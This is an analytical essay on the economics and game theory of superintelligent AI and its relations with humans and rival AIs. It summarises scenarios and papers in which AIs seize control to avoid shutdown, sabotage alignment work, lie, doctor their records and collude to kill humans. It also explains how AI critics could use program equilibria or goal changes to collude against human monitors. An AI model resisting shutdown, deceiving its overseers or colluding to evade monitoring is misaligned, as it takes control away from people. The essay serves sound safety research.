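Humans do better here than when a patient AI skims off part of what they produce, because they get paid. But the threat works only if they all keep to it. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, shows that if an AI can buy the same thing from several groups of people, they undercut one another until none is better off than it would be without a deal. The threat also fails if the AI can make people work. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody has to trade with people they can force to produce. Thompson accepts that a superintelligence might enslave humans, but replies that a patient owner would feed, treat and educate its slaves if this raised their output. This reply gives little reason for optimism,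 though it does give a reason to expect less gratuitous cruelty.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome, in which an AI takes everything, requires three conditions to hold at once:

- humans can't credibly punish the AI
- humans can't leave
- the AI cares little about the future

### Whether human work stays worth having

The paper has had little published response. The economics blog Marginal Revolution, in *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence* (2025), welcomed it as the kind of serious model that people who warn of AI doom have mostly failed to produce, but added that no single paper should be "the final word". Mohseni doesn't cite Thompson and reaches a much gloomier conclusion, mainly by considering what happens when AI no longer depends on people.

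Thompson thinks human work will stay valuable mainly because of *comparative advantage*, the principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might mine zinc faster than any human. But if its computing power is more valuable for designing nanomachines, it does better to leave the mining to people.

The principle of comparative advantage is correct, but it assumes that both parties will continue to exist. It shows who should do which task, but not what anyone gets paid, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes. It also doesn't show that the weaker party's work is worth more than the land it lives on. Suppose a valley feeds a hundred people, who mine zinc worth 10 units a year to the AI. If solar panels and robots in the same valley would produce 50, the AI gains 40 a year by removing the people, even though mining was the right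 job for them.

*The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (Yudkowsky, 2024) makes the same argument about sunlight. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that spared it would be giving up about the same fraction as $77 is of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault doesn't hand out $77 just because he can afford to, and that an AI that doesn't care about humans would leave them their light only if they could turn it into something worth more to the AI than what the AI could make with it.

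Horses are the usual precedent. The historian Matthew Lowenstein, in *The Obsolescence of the Horse*, describes how railways at first increased the demand for horses, because the growing economy needed more short-distance haulage than the trains had replaced. People who had predicted the horse's decline were wrong for decades. Around 1920, the United States had more than 25 million horses, ponies and donkeys. Machines were by then becoming able to do almost everything a horse could, and the number later fell to about 3 million. People were still fond of horses, but that wasn't enough to make them keep setting aside the land to feed them all.

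Competition between farmers didn't save horses, and probably hurt them, because a farmer who kept his horses out of loyalty had to compete with neighbours who had bought tractors. Humans, unlike horses, can own land and refuse to work, but ownership only helps if somebody can enforce it. Thompson assumes an AI that no government can punish.

In Mohseni's model, rival AIs bidding for human partners can raise humans' share of resources only up to a limit. An AI that doesn't care about people will leave them at most 1 − θ of all resources in return for their cooperation, where θ is the fraction of its output that it could still produce without them. If human cooperation accounts for 40% of output, humans can get up to 40% of the resources, and if it accounts for 1%, they can get up to 1%. Competition raises the price of what humans supply, but Mohseni writes that it "does not create demand"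 for it.

A small share of resources could still be enough for people if AI makes the world much richer. In the version of the model that Mohseni uses for calculations, if AI makes the resources people hold ten times as productive, they need only a tenth as much to be as well off as they were before AI. They could then do well from trade even if the AI could produce almost 90% of its output alone. Mohseni's standard is also more demanding than Thompson's, because people who lose half their income to skimming every year have avoided total confiscation but may be much worse off than before AI. Still, the argument fails once θ reaches 1, however much growth there is, because the AI then loses something with every acre it leaves to humans and gets nothing back.

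The same thing happens in Thompson's own inequality. His AI holds back because a theft would reduce its later income from 6 to 2. If robots can run the mines, its income hardly falls. If its income after a theft, *s*, is 5, the minimum discount factor at which it holds back rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If *s* is 6, the minimum is 1, and since discount factors are below 1, even an extremely patient AI then steals.

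The AI may also steal before the robots are ready. Suppose δ is 0.9 and each year there is a 50% chance that human output becomes worthless to the AI. Next year's zinc is then worth only 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 times as much to the AI as this year's, so it steals now.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* roughly guesses a one in three chance that wages fall below what a person needs to live on within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100 years. It adds that people could still live well on dividends, government support or charity. All of these require either someone to enforce property rights or taxes against the AI, or an AI that chooses to be generous.

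Trade could also fail because the weaker side doesn't adopt what the stronger side sells. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (2026) describes a model in which this happens once some agents are much more powerful than the rest, and the weaker agents gain nothing from the powerful ones. Thompson accepts that a self-sufficient superintelligence may have no interest in human goods and suggests that humans could pay it to pollute less, but it is hard to see what they would pay with in that case.

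### Whether people could leave, and rivals would take less

In the model, people respond to theft by moving their production to a rival's area. Skilled workers could do this, but nobody can move a zinc mine. Rulers who lose people have also sometimes locked them in instead of treating them better, as East Germany did when it built the Berlin Wall in 1961. An AI that can defy every human government could presumably close a border too. Its rivals would have some reason to help people escape, because they would gain the refugees' output, but again only if that output were worth the trouble.

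Thompson doesn't derive the claim that rivals take less. He suggests that one might, for example because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent, but neither follows from competition. *The Market for Protection and the Origin of the State*, by the economists Kai Konrad and Stergios Skaperdas (2006), gives a reason to expect the opposite. Konrad and Skaperdas argue that for most of history, kings and warlords competed by fighting one another for land, and seldom by offering lower taxes. Serfs couldn't leave and free peasants had few other options, so a change of ruler made little difference to them.

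In Konrad and Skaperdas's model, peasants start out exposed to bandits. A lord can protect them with fewer resources than they would need to protect themselves, but competing lords use up everything this saves by fighting each other. The population can end up no better off than it was with the bandits, or even worse off. A lord's promise to take less isn't credible unless the peasants are strong enough to enforce it.

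Modern states do compete for people and businesses that can move by lowering taxes, as Konrad and Skaperdas acknowledge. This may be because most of these states aren't fighting each other for territory. Superintelligences might also expect to lose more from war than they would gain, and Thompson rules war out by assuming that none can take from another. If that assumption is wrong, the fighting could harm humans more than losing part of what they produce.

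Rival AIs that don't fight may divide people up between them. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* gives the example of the Scramble for Africa, in which European states negotiated with one another over African territory and paid little attention to the people living there. Thompson recognises that if AIs colluded, humans could no longer leave one for another and would in effect face a monopolist. Mohseni adds that copies of one model, or several AIs run by one developer, may bargain as a single party.

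Patience makes this problem worse. Suppose the AIs agree to send back anyone who flees. Each could gain at first by keeping the refugees, but doing so would end an agreement that is worth more to a patient AI over time. Price-fixing cartels hold together for the same reason. So the patience that leads an AI to take a share of what humans produce, instead of seizing everything at once, also makes it more likely to keep an agreement with its rivals. Humans might avoid this if they can prevent the AIs from coordinating, as the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed.

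### Fear of its own creations

A superintelligence may also face rivals that it creates itself. In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2017) argues that this threat could stop it from seeking power at all. In his model, any agent can take everything owned by a weaker one. A new paperclip-making AI starts out weaker than humans, and Gans assumes that it can improve itself only by building other AIs for particular tasks. To become powerful, it would have to build one that specialises in gaining power.

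Once switched on, the new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI that built it and would have different goals. It would take its maker's resources, leaving the paperclip AI with no paperclips instead of some. The paperclip AI foresees this, so it never switches the new AI on. It would be willing to build a research AI, because it could still withhold resources from an AI that gains no power of its own. Gans concludes that if humans can't control a more powerful AI, an AI can't either, and that an AI would understand this well enough not to try.

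One objection to Gans's argument is that the paperclip AI could program the AI it creates to hand over whatever that AI seizes. Gans replies that the new AI could never be sure its job was finished, so it would keep gathering power, using resources that its maker wanted for paperclips. But he concedes that his argument fails if an AI can strengthen itself directly while keeping its original goals. In *AI and the paperclip problem*, a popular version of the paper published by VoxEU, he adds that the greater risk may be a human who deliberately builds an AI to acquire power. Thompson avoids the issue by assuming that his superintelligence is strong enough to control any agents it creates.

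An AI can also grow more powerful by running more copies of itself, which would probably share its goals, so it wouldn't have to trust an AI whose goals might differ. Gans's argument is more convincing about smarter successors. If nobody has worked out how to give an AI the goals they want, an AI only slightly better than humans at AI research might not know how either, and might prefer to wait before building a successor.

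But waiting is safe only for an AI without rivals, and Gans's model starts with just one AI. Suppose a paperclip AI sees a 40% chance of losing everything to its own successor if it builds one, and a 70% chance of losing everything to a rival's successor if it doesn't. It will build one. A rival that reasons the same way will too, although both would be safer if neither did.

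## Two rival superintelligences that settle with each other: the AI 2027 scenario

Thompson's superintelligences compete for what humans produce, but rivals can also settle with each other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario of how AI systems might overtake humans. It has two endings, and in both an American and a Chinese superintelligence secretly agree to divide the future between them. Almost everyone dies in one ending, while in the other humans go on to colonize the solar system.

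### The two endings

A fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. In September 2027 it has a model called Agent-4 that is better at AI research than any human. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewarded success at hard tasks and tested honesty only where honesty was easy to check. Its goals are to keep doing research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules as a constraint on those goals. Researchers find signs that it is sabotaging their alignment work. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 on whether to keep using it, and the scenario has a separate ending for each result.

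In the "race" ending, the committee keeps Agent-4 running. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose only goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. By early 2028 DeepCent's model, DeepCent-2, has worked out what Agent-5 is doing, because it would do the same. DeepCent-2's goals differ somewhat from Agent-5's, but the two agree to support each other against the humans. Each persuades its own country's military that the other country is building terrifying weapons, and so gains control of factories and weapons.

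In 2029 Agent-5 and DeepCent-2 propose a peace treaty under which a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Its official goal is for America and China to flourish, but its real goals are a compromise between those of its two predecessors. People live in luxury on a basic income until mid-2030, when Consensus-1 finds that they are in the way of its factories. It kills almost all of them with biological weapons and keeps scans of their brains.

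In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, catches them telling contradictory lies and shuts the model down. It goes back to an older model and makes it reason in readable English. The result, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but researchers can see how, and after many attempts they train an aligned version. By April 2028 they have Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence. DeepCent can't risk slowing down, so it picks a quick alignment method, which fails.

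That July, DeepCent-2 secretly tells Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. Safer-4 is stronger, so it gets most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 gets the rest. DeepCent-2 has little interest in Earth and leaves it to Safer-4. It will even accept the Chinese government's overthrow in exchange for a few percent more of space. Safer-4 reports all this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about a public peace treaty that serves as cover. Poverty ends, and around 2030 the AIs help protesters bring down the Chinese government. The United States dominates a new world government, and a tiny group of people controls the AIs.

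Consensus-1 enforces the deal in both endings. It runs on purpose-built chips, which the two countries install at the same pace. In an example from Kokotajlo and colleagues, a side that breaks the agreement when 30% of its chips have been replaced would have to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its opponent's. Neither AI has to trust the other, but both must know how to give a superintelligence exactly the goals they agreed on, and each must be able to check that the other hasn't tampered with the design.

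### Why equals may prefer a deal to a fight

James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) uses a simple model to explain why rational enemies would normally want to settle. War destroys things that both sides value, so both would do better to agree on something like the war's likely result without fighting.

Two parties, A and B, dispute a prize worth 1. If they fight, A wins everything with probability *p* and B wins everything otherwise. Fighting costs A an amount *a* and B an amount *b*. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to A and 1 − *p* − *b* to B. If *x* is A's share in a peaceful split, both parties prefer the split to war whenever

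*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *b*.

If A would win a war with probability 0.7 and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, A expects 0.6 from fighting and B expects 0.2. Any split that gives A between 0.6 and 0.8 therefore suits both. The width of this *bargaining range* is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting. An acceptable split exists however lopsided the balance of power, as long as fighting causes some loss, the prize can be divided and neither side enjoys gambling.

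Superintelligences may have even more reason than states to settle. If both plan to use the resources of space for billions of years, they would lose almost nothing from a short delay but could lose everything in a war. Agent-5 reasons this way about humans. It would rather start colonising space a few years late than take a risk that might let them stop it.

The formula includes no share for anyone else. If A and B are AIs that don't care about people, they don't count human deaths as a loss from war, and human property is part of what they divide. Humans get something only if they have power of their own or one of the parties values them.

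Humans still have power at the start of the race ending. In late 2027 Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but humans have nuclear weapons and could probably still shut it down, so it mostly follows the rules. Humans then hand over the weapons and factories that gave them bargaining power, and by 2030 they have nothing left to threaten it with.

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) models one AI facing humans. The AI earns a steady reward but risks being shut down at every step, unless it accepts a one-off loss to seize control. If it discounts future reward by 1% a step and the risk of shutdown is also 1% a step, cooperating is worth about 50 steps of reward and seizing control is worth 99 minus the loss. The AI therefore seizes control unless the loss exceeds about 49 steps of reward.

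Saklakov assumes that the takeover attempt always succeeds. In Fearon's formula this means *p* = 1, and the most humans could keep in a bargain is *a*, the amount the AI would lose by fighting them. A second AI could increase that loss, join the attempt or make it fail. Saklakov discusses such possibilities but proves no theorems about them, and leaves the case of several AIs to future work.

### What could prevent a settlement

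Wars do happen, so something must often keep the parties from a split that both would prefer. Small changes to the example are enough:

| Situation | Least A will accept | Most B will let A have | Possible deal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both think A wins with probability 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | Yes |
| War costs each side only 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.72 | Yes, but the range is narrow |
| B thinks A wins with probability only 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.50 | No |
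| A wins with probability 0.85 if it strikes first, 0.55 if B does | 0.75 | 0.65 | No |

Two sides that disagree about who would win may not be able to settle the question by sharing what they know, because each has a reason to exaggerate its strength, and proving an advantage can let the other side counter it. Fearon gives the example of Japan and Russia in 1904. Russia thought it would win easily and refused to compromise, while Japan's army chief put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russia had no reason to believe Japan if it said its army was better than Russia thought, and explaining its plan of attack would have spoiled the plan. An AI that knew a secret way into its rival's data centres would have the same problem, since the rival could block it as soon as it saw the proof.

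Rivals may also be unable to trust each other's promises. Fearon compares rivals who would gain a large advantage by striking first to two gunslingers. Both would rather live in peace than duel, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can believe the other's promise not to shoot. Repeated dealings don't help, because whoever is shot can't retaliate later.

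A promise is also hard to believe when it comes from a party that is about to become much stronger. Powell (2006) finds in *War as a Commitment Problem* that large, rapid shifts in power underlie several apparently different kinds of war. Suppose A's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.7 to 0.95. B expects to get 0.2 of the prize's value by fighting now, but if it waits, A will be able to take everything. A could offer B concessions before the shift, but if that period accounts for only a tenth of the prize's value, even conceding all of it gives B just 0.1, so B attacks. This is a serious problem for AIs in an intelligence explosion, because a lead of a few months could become overwhelming within weeks.

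Fearon also considers prizes that can't be divided, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. He doubts that indivisible prizes explain many wars, since states can usually offer money or draw lots. Powell argues that the problem in these cases is also whether the sides can trust each other's promises. A and B could draw lots with a 70% chance for A, which would give them 0.7 and 0.3 on average without the destruction of a war, but the loser would still have a strong reason to fight. Space is easy to divide, but deciding who builds the next superintelligence is more like deciding who takes the throne. Consensus-1 avoids that choice by serving both claimants.

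Consensus-1 also acts as an enforcer, like the sheriff the gunslingers lacked. But the race ending doesn't fully explain how the deal survives until Consensus-1 is built. DeepCent-2 is only mildly superhuman in early 2028, and by the middle of that year Agent-5 is "wildly superintelligent". Powell's argument suggests that DeepCent-2 should be alarmed, and that Agent-5 might do better to wait a few months and then dictate terms.

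If the AIs failed to agree and went to war, humans probably wouldn't be better off. By 2029 in the race ending, the weapons include insect-sized drones that poison soldiers before anyone notices them. The winner would care no more about humans than Consensus-1 does, and it would have no rival left. Humans could gain more from an earlier conflict, while they could still switch the systems off. In early 2028, only DeepCent-2 really understands Agent-5's plans, and it might expose them if it couldn't get a deal. But the Americans would have to believe a Chinese AI, and DeepCent-2 would have to risk closer scrutiny of itself.

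### One aligned AI among several

Kokotajlo now works with the AI Futures Project, which published a further scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). Two American competitors are only a month behind OpenBrain, instead of three to nine months as in the original, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026. Agent-4 doesn't let humans shut it down. It lets Chinese hackers steal a copy, allies with DeepCent's misaligned model (here called Deep-2), and later spreads its weights across the internet. More than a dozen governments start using it. Meanwhile, one of the competitors, Elaris Labs, has built an aligned model, Elara-3.

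Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their chance of taking over at only 10% and expect it to fall as Elara-3 improves. They offer a deal instead, backed by enough conventional and biological weapons to do terrible damage. Deep-2 gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of the United States and its allies. Humans also keep Earth. The three AIs build another Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement.

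| | Race ending | Slowdown ending | 2026 scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned AI | None | Safer-4 | Elara-3 |
| Misaligned AIs | Agent-5, DeepCent-2 | DeepCent-2 | Agent-4, Deep-2 |
| Do the AIs settle? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enforcer | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
| What humans get | Death for almost all | Earth and most of space | Earth and a quarter of space |

The AIs make a deal every time, and the same kind of successor enforces it. The American AI is also the stronger of the two in both original endings. Humanity's survival depends on whether at least one strong party is aligned, because that party brings human interests into the bargain. The bargain also answers Yudkowsky's point that an indifferent superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth even a little sunlight, since DeepCent-2 spares Earth in return for something it wants.

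The aligned AI has to be strong enough that its rival would lose a lot in a war. If Safer-4 had a 5% chance of winning and would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the prize by fighting, the expected value of fighting would be negative, so it could not credibly threaten war. It also matters whom the AI is aligned with. Safer-4 serves a committee of American officials and executives, and the rest of humanity does well in the slowdown ending largely because that committee treats them well.

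Caring about people also makes an AI easier to extort. Agent-4 and Deep-2 would probably lose a war against Elara-3, yet they get three-quarters of space because Elara-3 dislikes risk and can't bear the deaths a war would cause. Their own estimate implies that Elara-3 has a 90% chance of winning. At those odds, by Fearon's formula, Elara-3 should settle for a quarter of space only if it considers the harm from war at least as bad as losing 65% of the prize. An AI in its position that was indifferent to the deaths would have held out for much more.

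Having more developers makes it more likely that at least one builds an aligned AI, but also that at least one builds a misaligned one. Suppose each developer has a 30% chance of building an aligned AI, independently of the others. Going from one developer to three raises the chance of at least one aligned AI from 30% to 66%, and the chance of at least one misaligned AI from 70% to 97%. Real developers copy one another's methods, so they would often succeed or fail together, and adding developers would raise the chance of an aligned AI by less. Competition could also make all of them careless. If it cut each developer's chance from 30% to 11%, three competing developers would be no more likely to produce an aligned AI than one developer without competition.

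It is unclear whether aligned or misaligned AIs would have the advantage if both existed. According to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, aligned AIs have human support and don't have to keep a false story consistent. Misaligned AIs can break laws and act without asking permission, and they do better wherever attack is easier than defence. In the scenario, US officials have Elara-3 and Agent-4 investigate each other. Elara-3 correctly concludes that Agent-4 is misaligned, but Agent-4 has doctored its own records and casts enough suspicion on Elara-3 to leave human scientists unsure.

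### Flaws and revisions

Kokotajlo has conceded that the slowdown ending is flawed because Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" when humans decide to shut it down, and he thinks it would probably find some way to resist. This makes the good ending look less likely, since it depends on humans removing a misaligned AI in time to build an aligned one. He also finds the 2026 scenario a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic, and thinks the United States might have kept racing and won, or a world war might have broken out.

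The forecasts have also changed. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario, their median forecasts for AGI, or roughly human-level AI, ranged from 2028 to 2035. They chose 2027 because it was the single most likely year. In July 2025 they added a year and a half to their median forecast for an AI that can do all of a top company's coding, and in December they replaced a graph after finding a mistake in one of its curves. These changes don't affect the bargaining argument, which would apply just as well in 2035.

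A scenario is an illustration, not evidence, because its authors decide what happens. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but those are also guesses about machines that nobody has built. They first wrote the race ending, which seemed most plausible to them, and then looked for a way for humans to stay in control from the same starting point, which they found harder to write. Consensus-1 returned in a new scenario in 2026, whose author tried other endings and ran into problems with them. He says he took the idea from *AI 2027*, so its return doesn't confirm it.

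## Drexler's proposal to use many AI systems and prevent collusion

The AIs in the *AI 2027* scenarios strike a deal every time, and nobody has set things up to prevent it. Eric Drexler, best known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks humans could prevent such deals. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022) and again in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), he argues that humans can get reliable work out of superintelligent systems they don't trust, as long as several different systems compete and check one another. The obvious danger is *collusion*, in which the AIs cooperate against the interests of the humans they should be serving.

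### Making collusion difficult

Drexler's argument is about *oracles*, Bostrom's term for AI systems that only answer questions. He allows that an oracle might have hidden goals and give deceptive answers to further them. Suppose people want a vaccine against a new virus. Several AIs propose designs, and others look for faults in them. Humans choose a design with the help of AI advisers. Specialised AIs then carry out the plan in small steps within a fixed budget, while another group monitors the work and reports to humans. A design with a hidden danger gets through only if every critic misses the danger or keeps quiet about it.

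Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier and six opposite conditions that make it harder. He also describes ordinary design choices that would bring about the second set:

| Collusion is easier if | Collusion is harder if | Design choice |
|---|---|---|
| There are few AIs | There are many | Ask several systems for competing proposals |
| It works even if some AIs refuse | It fails if one AI refuses | Use several critics, any of which can expose a bad answer |
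| The AIs have similar histories and goals | They differ, and some have opposing goals | Give critics the goal of finding faults in the proposals |
| Any AI can communicate with any other | Information flows through a few channels | Connect systems only where the work requires it |
| They deal with each other repeatedly and see what the others do | Each task is a single round | Use fixed models that don't remember earlier tasks |
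| They all know these facts about their situation | They lack that shared knowledge | Give each system only what its task requires |

A company might adopt much of this scheme even if it weren't worried about takeover, because competition tends to improve proposals and critics also catch honest mistakes.

The first three conditions depend on each other. Suppose each critic would keep quiet about a dangerous flaw with probability 90%, independently of the others. With one critic the flaw gets through 90% of the time, with 20 critics 12% of the time, and with 50 critics about 0.5% of the time. Adding critics helps this much only if they are independent and one objection is enough to stop a plan. If humans went by a majority vote of the 20 critics, the flaw would almost always get through. And if the critics were 20 copies of one model, they would usually all object or all keep quiet, which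 would put the risk back near 90%.

Stopping a plan whenever a single critic objects would block many good plans. If each of 20 critics independently objects to a good plan 10% of the time, 88% of good plans will face at least one objection. Humans can't throw all of those away, so they have to tell good objections from bad ones, even though they are the least intelligent party involved.

Limiting communication between the models could also hinder their design work. In online discussions of the proposal, Drexler accepts that the models which develop and test plans may need to exchange messages that humans can't read, because ordinary language is inadequate for design work even among engineers. He would have humans concentrate on the finished plan, which has to consist of concrete actions, and favour plans with clear explanations that survive scrutiny. Allowing unreadable messages is a substantial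 concession, because the models could also use them to offer to collude.

### Yudkowsky's objection and Christiano's reply

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect disaster, Yudkowsky imagines 20 superintelligences with different goals sharing a world with humanity. He thinks they would obviously cooperate with each other and not with humans. Cooperation requires each party to know what the others will do, and superintelligences, unlike humans, could work this out by reasoning about one another's code.

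His example is an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. Humans have a second AI check the designs, but it secretly wants paperclips. The designer can commit itself to giving half the universe to any checker that lets its designs through. The designer doesn't have to find out what the checker wants, and the checker only has to verify that the commitment is real. Or the designer could hide inside its design a new superintelligence that would divide the universe between the two AIs, much as Consensus-1 does in *AI 2027*.

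If this is right, restricting communication may not help much, because the design itself contains the offer to collude and the checker has to see the design. Drexler answers in his 2022 essay that a superintelligence clever enough to deduce that other AIs are involved would also deduce that some of them are critics with different knowledge and opposing jobs, and would conclude that collusion is risky. He also thinks the burden of proof is on his critics, and wrote in reply to them that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem". Since he claims only that *some* arrangements prevent collusion, an example of one that fails doesn't refute him. That logic is fair, but it is less reassuring to an engineer who has to pick an arrangement before anyone has tried one on a superintelligence.

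Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He doesn't expect AIs to reason about each other's code in the early period, when it would matter most for humans trying to use AI safely. He thinks early systems will probably be so messy that they can understand each other, or themselves, only as humans would, by watching behaviour and using the same research tools.

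Christiano also thinks Yudkowsky is wrong to focus on the AIs' incentives, because developers can keep training until they find an AI that raises compelling objections to other AIs' proposals. Yudkowsky would then have to show both that the AIs would want to cooperate and that training for good objections wouldn't produce a working check. Christiano complains that Yudkowsky switches between these two claims, but adds that he may be misreading him.

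Christiano had explained the idea about training in an earlier essay, *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). Two AIs each get a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth +1 to the thief. If the other AI steps in, it gets +1 and the thief gets −2. Although each is rewarded for stopping the other, both can gain 1 a day if they steal and neither steps in, compared with 0 if nobody steals. They can reach this outcome by making binding promises, or by retaliating the next day if the other steps in. If they meet only once, they may still manage it by reading each other's reasoning. Christiano considers several such routes, finding another each time he blocks one, and says he doesn't know whether there are more.

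He then asks whether training would produce AIs that look for these routes. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, repeatedly makes small changes to a model, each in a direction that would have improved its score in the situation it has just faced. If the situation is a theft in progress, and stepping in scores +1 while looking away scores 0, training pushes the model towards stepping in. Gradient descent treats the theft as fixed and gives the model no credit for a favour the other AI might return later, so it doesn't reward the two models for ignoring each other's thefts.

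This is a good argument for systems trained one decision at a time. Christiano acknowledges that the mathematical guarantee behind it assumes a simpler kind of training problem than real neural networks present, and that training might produce a model that has its own goals and colludes to achieve them. He agrees that developers who combine several AIs with conflicting long-term goals should expect some compromise between those goals. The argument is also weaker if developers score models on the result of a long task in which they interact repeatedly, because trading favours then raises their scores. AI agents now often work on one task for hours, so this could well happen.

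Another difficulty is that, at some level of capability, an AI with almost any motive would do well in training, because doing well keeps it in use. Christiano concedes this in his 2022 reply. A critic that wants paperclips may therefore expose every flaw during training and later keep quiet about the one that matters. Selecting for good objections doesn't rule this out unless the AI can't tell training from real use.

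The two also disagree about whether humans could judge the objections. Christiano says checking an answer is much easier than producing it in almost every field. Yudkowsky says any plan powerful enough to save the world will depend on facts that humans don't know, so they won't be able to foresee what it does. Each seems right about some tasks. Anybody can run a program to check a critic's claim that it crashes on a certain input, but when a critic says a new microbe will turn dangerous in ten years, humans are mostly choosing which AI to believe.

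Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree less about superintelligence itself than the tone of their exchange suggests. Yudkowsky writes that playing AIs off against each other stops working *if* the AIs become able to coordinate by reasoning about code, and Christiano thinks humanity would be very unlikely to keep control of incredibly powerful misaligned systems. They disagree mainly about how much useful work humans can get from AIs before that point, including work on making later AIs safe.

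### How one program can trust another

Humans find promises hard to verify because they can't read each other's minds. But one computer program can read another. John von Neumann, a founder of both computer science and game theory, pointed out in the 1940s that a program is both a set of instructions and a file. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz applied this idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard example of two parties who would both gain from cooperating but each do better by betraying the other.

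Suppose humans have two AIs check each other's work. Each AI has hidden something harmful in its own work and has noticed what the other has hidden. The humans reward any AI that reports the other. The first number in each cell is what A gets and the second is what B gets:

| | B keeps quiet | B reports A |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps quiet | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A reports B | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps quiet, A gets 5 by reporting and 3 by keeping quiet. If B reports, A gets 1 by reporting and 0 by keeping quiet. A does better by reporting either way, and the same is true of B, so both report, as the humans want, and get 1 each. The AIs would prefer to both keep quiet and get 3 each, but if they meet only once, neither has any reason to keep a promise to stay quiet.

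Tennenholtz has each player submit a program that can read the other player's program before it acts. In this example, both AIs might submit the following:

*If the other program is identical to this one, keep quiet. Otherwise, report.*

The two programs are identical, so both keep quiet and each AI gets 3. If A submits any other program, B's program finds a difference and reports A, which leaves A with at most 1. Neither AI can gain by switching, so this is an equilibrium. The same reasoning works for any payoffs in which betraying a cooperator is best for an AI, mutual cooperation is second, mutual betrayal is third and being the only cooperator is worst.

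The result weakens one of Drexler's conditions, that tasks last a single round. This condition stops AIs from enforcing a deal by retaliating later, but these programs enforce it within the round. Rewarding informers doesn't prevent this either, since the reward of 5 was already available.

Tennenholtz also proves more generally that programs of this kind can sustain any combination of strategies that gives each player at least its *threat point*, the most it can guarantee itself when all the others try to minimize its payoff. In the example, the threat point is 1. The AIs could agree that B always keeps quiet while A reports half the time, which gives A an average of 4 and B an average of 1.5. They could also end up with 1 each, as the humans intended. The theorem shows that collusion can be stable when programs can read each other, but not whether they will collude or which of the many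 possible deals they would choose.

A deal that depends on exact copying is also fragile. Two programs that behave identically will fail the test if one contains an extra space, and two companies working separately would almost never write the same file. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) therefore proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability, say 5%, and otherwise simulates how the other program acts towards it and does the same.

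When two such programs meet, each simulates the other, which simulates the first, and so on. At each level there is a 5% chance that the simulation stops with a decision to cooperate, so the chain is about 20 levels long on average. Every level above the last one copies that decision, so both programs cooperate. A program that always betrays its partner would get 5 only 5% of the time and 1 the rest of the time, an average of 1.2 instead of 3. Oesterheld's program cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, even if their texts differ.

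Both constructions assume that each program can read the other and that the program it reads is the one that will run. Tennenholtz ensures this by having one shared computer run all the programs. Humans who followed Drexler's advice wouldn't give their AIs such a computer, or let one AI run simulations of another. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the importance of Drexler's restrictions on information than for the claim that superintelligences would get around them.

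### Making a promise credible by changing one's goals

An agent may not have to reveal its whole program if it can reveal its goals. Bostrom thought an agent might make keeping its word a final goal so that others would deal with it. Citing Shulman's work, he added that agents able to change their goals flexibly and visibly could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

In the example above, suppose that A changes itself so that it dislikes reporting an AI that has kept quiet about it as much as losing 3 points. If B keeps quiet, reporting B is then worth 5 − 3 = 2 to A, which is less than the 3 it gets by keeping quiet too. If B reports A, this dislike doesn't apply, and A still prefers reporting. Once B makes the same change and each can see that the other has made it, keeping quiet is the better choice for both as long as each expects it of the other. Any dislike greater than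 2 points is enough, because an AI would otherwise gain 2 points by betraying the other.

After this change, A still wants paperclips and gives up only the option of betraying a partner that has kept its side of the bargain. This helps explain why an agent that normally protects its goals might alter them for a deal. A could make the same kind of promise to humans if they could verify the change. Yudkowsky's claim that humans can't join the superintelligences' deals depends on the AIs being able to read each other's goals while humans can't.

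### Whether large neural networks can be read in this way

The programs in Tennenholtz's proof are a few lines long, whereas a large AI model consists of billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand. Researchers can't yet reliably work out a model's goals from those numbers. Yudkowsky calls them "giant inscrutable matrices" and thinks that humans couldn't use current methods to find out whether a model was planning to kill them. His argument that AIs would still make deals by inspecting each other therefore requires superintelligences to be much better than humans at reading these models.

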